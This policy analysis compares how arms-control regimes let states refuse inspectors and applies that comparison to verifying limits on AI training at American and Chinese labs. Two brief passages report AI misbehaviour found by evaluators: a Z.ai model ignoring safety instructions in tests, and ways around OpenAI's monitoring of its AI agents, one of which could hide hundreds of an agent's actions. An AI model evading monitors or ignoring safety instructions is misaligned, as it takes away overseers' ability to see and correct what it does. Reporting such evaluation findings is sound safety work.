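Replacing them would have been hard. Few people outside the companies and laboratories that enrich uranium understand the machinery well, and many of these experts work in Europe. France has its own enrichment industry, and Germany shares one with Britain and the Netherlands. Refusing citizens of those countries therefore excludes a large part of the expertise, much as refusing Americans or Russians would deprive the OPCW of munitions specialists.

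Iran gave a reason although it didn't have to. Its foreign ministry called the move retaliation for "political abuses" by the United States, France, Germany and Britain, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA blasts Iran over latest inspector exclusion* (2023). That is not an accusation against the inspectors themselves. Paragraph 9 does not forbid a state from punishing an inspector for her government's actions, and Grossi conceded that the move was "formally permitted". He also called it unprecedented. Iran had removed many more people in 2007, so what was new must have been its choice of whom to remove.

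The four governments that Iran blamed issued a joint protest three days later (German Federal Foreign Office, *Joint Statement on Iran's De-Designation of Experienced IAEA Inspectors*, 2023). In November, Grossi was still calling the loss a "very serious blow" to the IAEA's work (Reuters, *Iran's barring of inspectors is serious blow to IAEA's work, Grossi says*, 2023). The Board met that month and took no action against Iran (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Condemns Iran for Failure to Cooperate*). The remaining inspectors continued the inspections, but public evidence doesn't show whether they missed anything the removed experts would have noticed.

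### From refusing some inspectors to refusing all of them

By late 2026 it hardly mattered which inspectors Iran would accept, because the IAEA was inspecting almost nothing there. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and the IAEA has not been inside the damaged facilities since. A second war began on 28 February 2026. Israel National News reported in September that the IAEA had withdrawn its inspectors after the new attacks and had carried out only one inspection in the more than six months since, at the Bushehr nuclear power plant in June.

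The IAEA has therefore lost track of 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent. It estimates that this could supply up to ten nuclear weapons if Iran enriched it further (La Nouvelle Tribune, *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA*, 2026). Grossi has called access "Iran's legal obligation". On 18 November he said the IAEA could not confirm that Iran's nuclear activities were peaceful (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026).

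Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, ruled out access on 15 November until the war had ended for good and Iran's conditions had been met. He suspected that the IAEA wanted to inspect the sites to find out how well American weapons had worked. Any inspector who reported which halls had survived would show an attacker where to strike again. Refusing individual inspectors could not prevent this, because the findings go to a Board on which the attackers can have seats. Four days later, at a Board meeting, the United States, Britain, France and Germany pressed Iran to let inspectors back and accused it of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that this was blaming the victim (Press TV, 2026, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*).

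In September 2026 the Board referred Iran to the Security Council, saying Iran had not cooperated with an investigation into uranium traces at undeclared sites. Of the 35 members, 23 voted in favor, and Russia, China and Niger voted against. Israel National News reported that this was the Board's first such referral of Iran in 20 years, so none of Iran's removals of inspectors in 2007, 2010 and 2023 had led to one.

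### Iraq tries to exclude the Americans

Iraq had no right to refuse inspectors from the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) on any grounds. The Security Council created UNSCOM in Resolution 687 of April 1991, after the Gulf War, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. UNSCOM picked its own inspectors, mostly experts on loan from governments, and Iraq had promised to let them enter and leave the country without hindrance. The Council was the check on abuse.

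On 29 October 1997 Iraq told the Council that it would no longer deal with Americans working for UNSCOM and gave those in the country a week to leave. Inspectors of other nationalities could stay. Iraq also wanted to end flights by an American U-2 spy plane that took photographs for UNSCOM. The Council had shown signs of division six days earlier, when five members, including China, France and Russia, abstained on a resolution threatening Iraq with new penalties.

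Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who led UNSCOM, would not let Iraq choose his teams. He kept sending teams of mixed nationality, and Iraq turned them away because they included Americans. He reported to the Security Council that Iraq had meanwhile moved equipment out of view of UNSCOM's monitoring cameras.

On 12 November the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1137, which condemned Iraq's conditions and banned foreign travel by Iraqi officials who had obstructed inspections. Iraq expelled the Americans the next day. Butler then withdrew nearly everyone else, leaving a skeleton staff in Baghdad. The United States sent more forces to the Gulf, while Russia negotiated with Iraq and promised to work for an end to the sanctions. On 20 November Iraq agreed to let all the inspectors return, including the Americans, and they were back the next day.

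The dispute had lasted about three weeks. It is hard to tell whether the Council's resolution, the American forces or the Russian offer ended it, because all three came at once. By refusing to continue without the American inspectors, Butler denied Iraq the inspections without Americans that it wanted, but he also left UNSCOM with almost nobody on the ground for several days.

Iraq's suspicions had some basis. Early in 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's work to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. By then the inspectors had left, and they never returned under UNSCOM. That December the Council set up a successor and required it to recruit inspectors from as many regions as possible and employ them as United Nations officials, rather than leave them employed by their governments. Iraq still had no veto over inspectors.

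### When every inspector is a rival

New START, the 2010 treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, used inspectors from the two rival governments instead of neutral ones. Americans inspected Russian bases and Russians inspected American ones, up to 18 times a year on each side. Each country sent the other a list of its inspectors for agreement. Since every inspector worked for the rival government, neither country could complain about an inspector on that ground.

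Once a host had agreed to an inspector, it could object to her only on limited grounds, which are in the treaty's annex on inspections, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative as NTI's *Annex on Inspection Activities*. It had to establish one of the following:

- She was under indictment for a crime on its territory.
- A court had convicted her of a crime.
- It had expelled her.
- She had broken the conditions governing inspections.

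The other side then had to recall her at once if she was in the country, and remove her from its list.

The annex gave the host more freedom to reject aircrew, whom it could simply declare unacceptable. START I, the 1991 treaty that limited the same kinds of weapons, made a similar distinction. Its inspection rules, which FAS also publishes, let a host object to a listed inspector only for an indictment, a conviction or an expulsion. But the host could reject aircrew, or the monitors who kept a continuous watch on missile production, as unacceptable. The negotiators may have thought that a monitor living near a missile factory for weeks had more time to spy than an inspector on a short visit. Pilots are also easier to replace than missile experts.

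A government could abuse these grounds by indicting an inspector on a false charge or expelling her in a diplomatic quarrel. But her own government would see that formal step and could do the same to one of the host's inspectors. Suspicion alone was not enough, so a host with secret evidence of spying had to either expel the inspector or accept her.

The two governments could accept this because they had agreed in detail what the inspectors would see. Inspectors read each missile's identifying number from a spot their escort chose, and the escorts decided how the inspectors travelled. Only one team could be at a site at a time. At least two members of each team had to speak the host's language, which the OPCW cannot guarantee for its own teams.

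There seems to be no public case of either side using the four grounds against a named inspector. The system failed for other reasons. The two countries stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia barred inspections of its sites. *U.S. Conditions Talks on New START Inspections* (Bugos, 2022) reports Russia's complaint that its inspectors and aircrew had trouble getting visas. JURIST's *Russia halts nuclear arms inspections under New START treaty with US* (2022) describes a related complaint that Russian inspectors' flights to the United States were restricted, while Americans travelling to Russia faced no similar restrictions. The State Department denied that its sanctions prevented Russian inspections.

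On 1 June 2023, the United States retaliated by revoking the visas of Russian inspectors and aircrew, denying their pending applications and cancelling the clearances for their aircraft. The US State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) called this a lawful response to Russian violations and offered to reverse it if Russia complied again. The United States announced its measures publicly, whereas Syria let some of its visa decisions pass as delays. The American measures probably had little effect on Russia, because Russia had not announced an inspection in the United States since 25 February 2020.

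New START expired in February 2026, leaving the United States and Russia without a limit on their long-range nuclear weapons for the first time in decades (Lewis and Stein, 2026). Kommersant (2026) reported that they were not negotiating a replacement.

### The test ban treaty's nationality rule

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has no routine inspections. A member that suspects a secret nuclear explosion can request an inspection, which at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council must approve. Up to 40 inspectors would then search the suspected area.

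Part II of the treaty's Protocol bars citizens of the accusing and accused states from every inspection team, as the CWC does for challenge inspections.

Otherwise a state can refuse inspectors much as it can under the CWC, with the same 30-day periods and a similar referral of inspector shortages to the treaty's own Executive Council.

The lists differ from the OPCW's in two useful ways. Governments can nominate inspectors themselves, so the pool could include experts who don't work for the organisation full-time. The lists also give each person's date of birth, which makes vetting easier.

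The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's rules for refusing inspectors have never been used in a real inspection, because the treaty has not entered into force. The United States, China and several other countries whose ratification it requires have not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The organisation preparing for the treaty held a large practice inspection in Jordan in late 2014, but the dispute was invented, so no government had to decide whether it trusted the inspectors coming to look for its secrets.

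### Five sets of rules compared

| Regime | Who can inspect | Grounds the host needs | Check on abuse | Main case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWC | OPCW staff, unless the state refuses them | None | Director-General reports a shortage to the Executive Council | United States struck off Cubans and Iranians, about 1998 |
| IAEA standard agreement | IAEA staff whom the state has accepted | None | Director General refers repeated refusals to the Board | Iran removed enrichment experts, 2023 |
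| UNSCOM | Anyone UNSCOM chose | Host had no right to refuse | Security Council could impose penalties | Iraq expelled Americans, 1997 |
| New START | The rival's citizens, from an agreed list | Indictment, conviction, expulsion or breach of inspection conditions | The rival could respond in kind | Russia barred all inspections, 2022 |
| Test ban treaty | Listed inspectors, except citizens of the accuser and the accused | None | Director-General refers a shortage to the Executive Council | None, as the treaty is not in force |

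UNSCOM's rules made abuse most visible. Iraq had no right to exclude anyone, so it openly breached the rules when it excluded the Americans. It announced the exclusion in a letter to the Security Council. New START's grounds for refusal would also have exposed a bad-faith objection, at least to the other government, because the host had to cite an indictment, a conviction or some other fact that the inspector's government could check.

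The CWC, the IAEA agreement and the test ban treaty let a host refuse people without giving a reason, so outsiders may never hear of a refusal. Iran's removal of the enrichment experts became public because Grossi chose to announce it the same day. He withheld their names and nationalities, but the fraction he gave was enough to show how serious the loss was. The CWC's designation rules don't expressly forbid an OPCW Director-General from doing the same, but he would be publicising something lawful and would probably anger the government concerned.

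Openly abusing refusals did not always hurt the state responsible. Butler withdrew his teams when Iraq excluded the Americans, and Arias held back his whole team when Syria refused one expert. Iraq gave way within days, but Syria did not. One likely reason is that Iraq needed UNSCOM to confirm that its weapons were gone before the Council would lift the ban on its oil exports. Syria had little to gain from a completed inspection. New START relied on a similar incentive, since a country that blocked inspections could expect to lose its own inspections of the other side, but this works only while both sides want to inspect.

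Iran faced almost no formal consequences under the IAEA's rules for refusing inspectors in 2023. A fixed limit on refusals, such as automatic referral to the Board once a state had refused a fifth of the inspectors proposed to it, would not have been triggered. The eight people whom the diplomats described made up a third of the core experts, but well under a fifth of the list of 140. The limit would have to count specialists separately to catch a case like Iran's.

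## What an AI lab inspector could learn, and who is let in today

An inspector checking a limit on AI training would start by accounting for computer time, as nuclear inspectors account for uranium and chemical inspectors for phosgene. No treaty provides for such inspections yet, though researchers have proposed several kinds of international AI inspectorate.

### Checking a limit on training

A company trains an AI model by running a program on thousands of specialised chips, often for months. The program gradually adjusts the weights, which are the numbers that make up the model. The total amount of arithmetic, called compute, is a rough guide to how capable the model will be, so a treaty might cap compute.

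Suppose two governments agreed that no lab would train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations (a 1 followed by 27 zeros). A lab with 100,000 chips, each doing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, would reach the limit in about 116 days.

The inspector would first ask for compute logs, which record what ran on which chips and for how long. She could check them much as chemical inspectors check a material balance. A lab with 100,000 chips has 876 million chip-hours a year, and a training run at the limit takes about 278 million. If the logs accounted for only 590 million, the missing 286 million would be enough for a secret run. If the lab said the chips had been idle or broken, she would want to see repair records and electricity bills.

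Logs that add up can still be false. A lab could label a training run as work for customers, and the inspector might have to read the code that ran to check the label. A lab can also save a half-trained model, known as a checkpoint, and resume training later, so she might need the training code to tell whether two runs below the limit were really one run above it.

A cap on compute also misses better training methods, which can let a lab build a stronger model with the same number of operations. If the treaty also limited dangerous abilities, the inspector would need evaluation results, meaning the scores and transcripts from tests of what the model can do.

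She would need the weights least. She would never have to hold a copy, because the lab could run her tests on its own machines while she watched. To confirm that it was testing the right model, she could compare a digital fingerprint of the weights (a short code computed from the file) with one the lab had recorded when training ended.

### What a hostile government would gain

The table ranks these materials by their value to a hostile government, starting with the most valuable.

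| Material | What a hostile government would gain | Could an inspector memorise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The finished model, without the cost of training it | No |
| Training code and methods | Help in building similar models and better ones | The main ideas |
| Evaluation results | Knowledge of what the model can do and where its safeguards fail | Some of them |
| Compute logs | The size and timing of the lab's projects | The totals |

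The weights are the first concern because a government could start using them almost immediately, on chips it already had, and could remove the model's safeguards. They would be most useful to a country with enough chips to run the model but too few to train it. But a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte. An inspector would need a device or a network connection to take them out, and the lab can control both.

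Training methods are probably the greater worry with an inspector, because she can carry them out in her head. The useful part of a method may be one sentence about which data to use, or in what order. Labs pay heavily for what researchers know. Wilkins, in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems*, relays reports that Meta offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses as high as nine figures, though such offers are partly for talent rather than secrets. A government that learned a method would still need chips and engineers to use it, and the method would lose its value once other labs found it for themselves.

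Evaluation results can also be dangerous, because testing whether a model helps people make weapons may produce instructions for making them. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* warns that such a test could release export-controlled information to whoever runs it.

Compute logs are the least sensitive of the four, but a rival could still learn from them that a lab had just finished its largest training run. If the logs showed where the chips were, they would also interest a military planner.

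The chemistry of the classic weapons agents is decades old and much of it is public, so most of the secrets at an ordinary chemical plant are commercial, such as its catalysts, yields and customers. A foreign company that stole a chemical process would still have to build a factory to use it, while one that stole an AI model's weights would need only computers.

An AI lab's secrets are also harder to hide from an inspector while she works. A chemical plant can use managed access to hide a control panel and still let the team check what the plant makes. At an AI lab, the code that shows what a job did also shows how the lab trains its models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that information companies consider crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to judging a model's risks. It reports that this has already led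 to redactions and to disputes between labs and outside evaluators.

### American rules on foreigners

American law doesn't generally require a security clearance to see a lab's weights or code, because they are usually trade secrets rather than classified information. A clearance would matter if an inspection involved classified work, such as some tests of whether a model can help design nuclear weapons.

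Executive Order 12968, signed by President Clinton in 1995, generally limits security clearances to American citizens. An agency can give a foreigner with special expertise limited access for a particular project, but only to information that the government could release to her own country. Investigators must also be able to check the previous ten years of her background. These rules probably bar a Chinese citizen from seeing anything an inspector would want to see.

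The process is slow even for Americans. *Building AI surge capacity* (2025), a study of how the US government could call on AI experts in an emergency, finds that existing hiring and clearance mechanisms are too slow for a national security crisis. An inspectorate that might have to send people at two days' notice would need its staff cleared in advance.

Export rules are more likely to affect an inspector, because they cover unclassified technology. If a company shows controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States, the government treats that as a "deemed export" to the foreigner's home country. The rule doesn't apply to American citizens or permanent residents (green card holders).

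A company that needs an export licence must apply separately for each person and include a résumé, which officials use to judge whether she might pass the technology on. She can't do the controlled work while the application is pending, whereas a chemical weapons inspector is accepted if the state doesn't respond.

Nationals of partner countries can see certain controlled technology without a licence, but Just Security notes that no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. The United States also has a policy of denying licences for them under its separate rules for military technology. According to Just Security, labs may have to keep some employees away from tests designed to draw out weapons-related answers.

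In June 2026 the government briefly went much further. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign staff in the United States. Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

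On 26 June a second letter exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. The department lifted the controls on both models four days later.

The order's legal basis was doubtful. According to Mondaq, the Commerce Department had previously advised companies that using software remotely, without receiving its code, was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. But the order took effect immediately, and a foreign inspector testing Mythos 5 that day would have lost access along with everybody else.

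Some officials had wanted a lasting rule. According to a source cited in Gold (2026), *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model after US government bans*, early discussions of a June executive order included the idea of barring foreign nationals from working on such models, but it never reached a draft. ANI's *US senators urge ban on Chinese citizens at national labs* reports that eleven senators asked the energy secretary in January to ban Chinese citizens from the national laboratories, where about 3,200 of them had approval to work in the 2024 fiscal year. The senators argued that vetting could not solve the problem because Chinese law obliges citizens to help the country's intelligence services, an argument that would rule out every Chinese inspector.

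### How labs screen their own staff

AI companies do much of their own vetting. Google and OpenAI tightened their screening of staff and job applicants in 2024 because they feared Chinese espionage, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Firms Tighten Staff Scrutiny Over China Spying Concerns*, which relays a Financial Times report. Wilkins writes that by mid-2025 OpenAI had also installed fingerprint scanners and cut the number of employees who could see sensitive projects.

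The labs can't simply refuse to hire foreigners. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. It recommends vetting people more closely the more harm they could do. Most staff would need only a check of their immigration status and a check against government lists. People who test unreleased models would be asked about their foreign contacts, and the few who could move the model weights would face the closest scrutiny.

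State law makes this harder in California, where most of the leading labs have their headquarters. If a lab hires an outside firm to investigate a person, it must tell them, get their written permission and let them ask for a copy of the report. Counterintelligence investigators don't want to show suspected spies what they know about them. A government avoids this problem when it refuses a chemical weapons inspector, because it doesn't have to give a reason. In a June memorandum, the president told the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to seek partnerships with AI companies to secure their models, which could include help with vetting. The agencies could then keep the evidence and give the lab only a recommendation.

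Rules based on citizenship can also miss people. Mint's *AI national security threat* reports that in October police arrested an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. He is a Saudi citizen and a permanent resident of the United States, so the deemed-export rule wouldn't have applied to him. The case has not been proved, but it suggests somebody may have thought a lab's conversations were worth stealing. In January a jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China.

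### Leaving China

China's state secrets law, revised in 2024, covers secrets in science and technology. People who handle such secrets need permission to go abroad. The counter-espionage law, revised in 2023, protects documents and data that bear on national security, whether or not anyone has marked them secret. It is unclear whether the government treats a private company's weights or training code as state secrets. If it does, a foreign inspector's ordinary notes could be evidence of a crime unless a treaty protected her, as the CWC protects its inspectors.

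Since early 2026, China has also required some AI specialists at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before travelling abroad, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Officials reportedly choose people by their importance to the country, not only by rank or employer. The government later extended the requirement to the spouses and children of certain executives, according to another Bloomberg report in The Business Times, *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*. Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and it isn't clear how many people the restrictions cover.

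The government has also acted openly. New rules that took effect on 15 September allow exit bans on people it considers a danger to industrial or technological security, according to AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

Under these restrictions, a Chinese engineer who needed permission for every trip could serve on an AI inspectorate only as long as Beijing allowed it. The CWC gives an inspector's own government no formal veto over her appointment. The curbs on relatives could also add to American worries about Beijing pressuring the engineer.

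### Outsiders already inside American labs

Several outside organisations already examine American AI models, mostly by agreement with the companies. Public reports describe the following conditions.

| Evaluator | Host | Reported citizenship or clearance condition |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Anthropic, OpenAI and others | Anthropic limited one model to American organisations |
| METR, SecureBio and Faculty | Anthropic | None reported |
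| METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire | OpenAI | None reported |
| European Commission | Any company offering a general-purpose model in the EU | None in the main legal provision |
| External auditors under the White House accord | Six companies | None reported |

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has probably had the deepest access of any foreign evaluator. Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers had received models at several stages of development, configurations the public never saw, and internal security information (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). AISI also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026.

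Anthropic did not let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before launching it on 1 September. AISI's director told a parliamentary committee that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to the model (ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). This is the clearest nationality condition on record, and it applied to the organisation rather than its staff. There is no public information on whether an approved American organisation could let its foreign employees use the model.

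Later that month, the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share their newest models with AISI until the American government had tested them, according to a Politico report summarised in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. An unnamed official said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". AISI had tested Astra a few weeks earlier, so the official may have meant only that the United States goes first. Even so, if the United States wants to see new models before Britain does, it is unlikely to let inspectors from a rival country see them at the same time.

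AISI vets its own people too. In job advertisements, it has required a basic government background check, preferred applicants who could pass a counter-terrorism check, and said that it may hire people of any nationality.

METR, an American nonprofit that studies the risks of AI systems, has the most experience of any private evaluator. Its first *Frontier Risk Report* drew on tests of internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and on evidence the companies had not published. The companies could decide which of that evidence became public, but METR says they had no editorial control over its report.

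In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to go further by admitting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. By mid-October Anthropic had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. It excluded customer data, legally privileged information and model designs. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings on risks. Reuters reported no condition about the six employees' citizenship.

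OpenAI had already tried stricter arrangements in a pilot from 21 July to 11 August. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the researchers' OpenAI laptops and other devices "never left the premises", according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers still found several ways around OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents, one of which could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and a short summary was made public.

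Like those at chemical plants, these precautions prevent copying, but a researcher can still remember what she learned. Reuters reported that AI companies worry about evaluators taking proprietary information to rivals.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's list of what they may receive, depending on the evaluation: checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documents and conversations with its researchers. He argues that this still falls short of employee-level access. Apollo Research, which began in London, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months, so OpenAI seems willing to admit organisations with foreign roots, though the nationalities of Apollo's staff are not public.

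The evaluators at OpenAI can therefore see some of the most sensitive materials in the ranking above. The published list does not mention compute logs, which are less sensitive but are what an inspector checking a training limit would want first. The evaluators are there to judge whether models are safe, so they have little reason to count chip-hours.

The labs choose these evaluators, much as a cheating state might like to choose its chemical inspectors. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Accenture, a consulting firm with which it already ran a joint business group. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess.

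The White House accord of 29 September also lets companies choose their auditor. Six technology companies promised to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, but the accord does not appoint one or prescribe a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Reports of its terms mention no citizenship or clearance requirement. The accord is voluntary, so the government would need some other power, such as export controls, to keep out a foreign auditor it distrusted.

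Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate general-purpose AI models without being invited, and it can appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to a model, including its source code. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine companies that refuse. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The experts must be competent and independent of AI companies, but Article 92 sets no citizenship or clearance requirement and gives the company and its home government no right to refuse an expert. It is unclear whether the Commission has used its Article 92 power yet.

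If the Commission demanded source code from an American lab, the lab might have to choose between breaking European law and breaking American export rules. Testing the model remotely could avoid the conflict, though the June order to Anthropic treated even remote access by foreigners as an export.

### Nobody from the other side

There is no public report of an American lab admitting an evaluator from a Chinese institution, or of a Chinese lab admitting a foreign evaluator to its offices or internal systems. Private arrangements may exist, but the rules in both countries make them unlikely. Some Chinese citizens do work in American AI. Just Security cites a study that found 72 percent of China-educated AI researchers now work at American institutions, although some may have become American citizens.

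Foreigners can test many Chinese models without visiting a lab, because companies such as DeepSeek and Z.ai publish the weights. Irregular, an AI security firm, reported that a Z.ai model carried out complex cyberattacks in simulations and repeatedly ignored safety instructions in other tests. But the weights do not show how much compute the company used, which methods it tried or what it has not released.

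In September the US and China agreed to a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said he expected them to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to bdnews24's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would let officials compare how they test their own countries' models, but Bessent did not propose that either side test the other's.

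Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the US and China to set up incident notifications rather than cooperate on technology. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought relations between the two countries might not allow much more than the modest results of the September summit.

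## Ways to choose inspectors for American and Chinese AI labs

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI training, each would want somebody to check the other's labs. A full draft of such an agreement details what they would examine, but has only two sentences on how governments would approve inspectors for a challenge inspection.

### What the proposals say about inspectors

The draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that believes AI much smarter than people could wipe them out. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a thousandth of the cap in the earlier example, and allowing runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations under supervision.

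Inspectors representing the United States and China would have to be at the data centre for each supervised run and approve it in writing before it started. They would check that the training code used only permitted methods, but they could not take data or storage devices away. Either side's inspectors could withhold approval or demand changes, and the draft does not limit their reasons.

Under the draft, the inspected state and the state requesting a challenge inspection would both have to approve the team. A technical body would work with governments to keep lists of approved inspectors, and the inspected state would have 24 hours to open the site. The draft sets no grounds for withholding approval, no deadline for answering and no minimum number of approved inspectors. If a state did not answer, the inspector would presumably not be approved, whereas the CWC treats no answer as acceptance.

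Neither power would need to refuse inspectors, though, because either could block a challenge inspection. The draft's Executive Council would start with only two members, the United States and China, and would have to approve each challenge inspection unanimously. Under the CWC, an accused state can't block a challenge inspection alone, because that takes three-quarters of the Executive Council.

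A host would have less to gain from turning away the inspectors who supervise declared training runs if those runs could not start without the inspectors' signatures. But this requirement would also let a rival hold up a lab's work for no good reason.

Other proposals concentrate on methods of checking. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) compare six ways to verify rules on large AI projects. They say they examine the procedures, "not what organizations should carry them out". But they recognise that inspectors could pose a threat to the host, and point to the practice in nuclear inspections of having the host's representatives accompany them continuously.

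In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) at Oxford University's Martin AI Governance Initiative address the problem that the openness a state needs to prove its compliance can also make it less secure. They mainly propose building data centres whose work can be verified without anyone seeing the code or data. They expect to need inspectors intensively while governments check the hardware, and only occasionally afterwards.

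Two simpler ideas would reduce how many experts an inspectorate needs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends inspecting only the largest clusters of chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical access can often make up for verification technology that isn't ready. They say international inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately. Neither job requires understanding how a lab trains its models.

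### Thirteen people out of 120

Checking training code does require that understanding. Suppose 120 people have it and are willing to become inspectors. Of these, 45 are American, 40 are Chinese and 35 come from other countries. If the treaty barred American and Chinese citizens, 35 would remain. If the United States then refused ten of them and China refused twelve others, 25 could inspect in the United States, 23 in China and only 13 in both.

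The inspectorate could send different people to each country, but this would not help much. China refused the twelve who could work only in the United States, so it would probably not believe their reports on American labs. The United States would probably not believe reports on Chinese labs from the ten who could work only in China, for the same reason.

If the two governments distrusted the same people, up to 23 could inspect in both countries. This is unlikely, because each government would mostly worry about links to the other. Thirteen people would make three teams of four, with one to spare. If four of them were ill or on leave, there would be enough for only two teams.

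Nobody knows how many people are qualified or which passports they hold. Studies of AI researchers usually record where they took their first degree, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls "a rough proxy for country of origin". By this measure, MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* found that people of American and Chinese origin made up 75 percent of the top researchers at American institutions, up from 58 percent in 2019. The other quarter came from elsewhere, close to the 29 percent in the example. Chinese graduates alone made up 38 percent in 2022, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, which cites the Paulson Institute.

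Newer figures show China keeping more of its graduates. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports that in 2025 nearly 70 percent of researchers with a first degree from China and a paper at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, were still in China, more than double the share in 2019.

Many Chinese AI researchers would be hard for a foreign government to vet. The Hoover Institution studied the 356 researchers credited on the Chinese company DeepSeek's main papers up to April 2026 and found that more than half had never had an affiliation outside China. An American official vetting someone in that group would have no foreign employer or university to ask about her. She might also need Beijing's permission to travel.

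Emigrants complicate any rule for choosing inspectors by nationality. The Carnegie Endowment followed 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019. In 2025, 87 of them were still at American universities or companies, according to Ben's Bites' *87 of the top 100 Chinese AI researchers*, which relays a New York Times headline. *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (Metz and Tan, 2025) reported that all 11 researchers Meta named when it announced its Superintelligence Lab were immigrants, seven of them born in China.

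A treaty that barred Chinese citizens from serving as inspectors would exclude even those who had worked in American labs for a decade. It would treat former Chinese citizens who had become American like any other Americans, even though China might not accept them as fair judges of its labs and the United States might worry that China could put pressure on their relatives.

Dual nationality could shrink the pool further. Suppose five of the 35 also hold American passports and the treaty bars them. If the governments refused the same 22 people as before, and none of the five was among them, eight would remain. If China would have refused all five anyway, there would still be 13. The problem would arise less often with Chinese passports, because China does not recognise dual nationality.

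### Testing five designs

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* refers to "national or international inspectors", but a rival's officials would raise different problems from the staff of a neutral body. The table applies five ways of choosing inspectors to the same 120 people. For each country, it counts only foreigners, because neither the US nor China would much trust the other's citizens to inspect labs in their own country.

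| Design | Could inspect in the US / China / both | How a host could block inspection | Likeliest serious leak | Would the rival believe a clean report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free refusal, as in the CWC | 25 / 23 / 13 | Refuse the best experts | Training methods, to a third country | Less with every refusal |
| Refusal on listed grounds | 73 / 78 / 31 | Bring false charges | Training methods, to the rival | Probably |
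| Third-country nationals only | 25 / 23 / 13 | Refuse the best experts | Training methods, to a third country | If it had accepted the team |
| Exchanged lists of rivals | 40 / 45 / 0 | Stop all inspections | Training methods, to the rival | Yes |
| Cleared by the host | 7 / 7 / 1 or 2 | Never finish the vetting | Very little | No |

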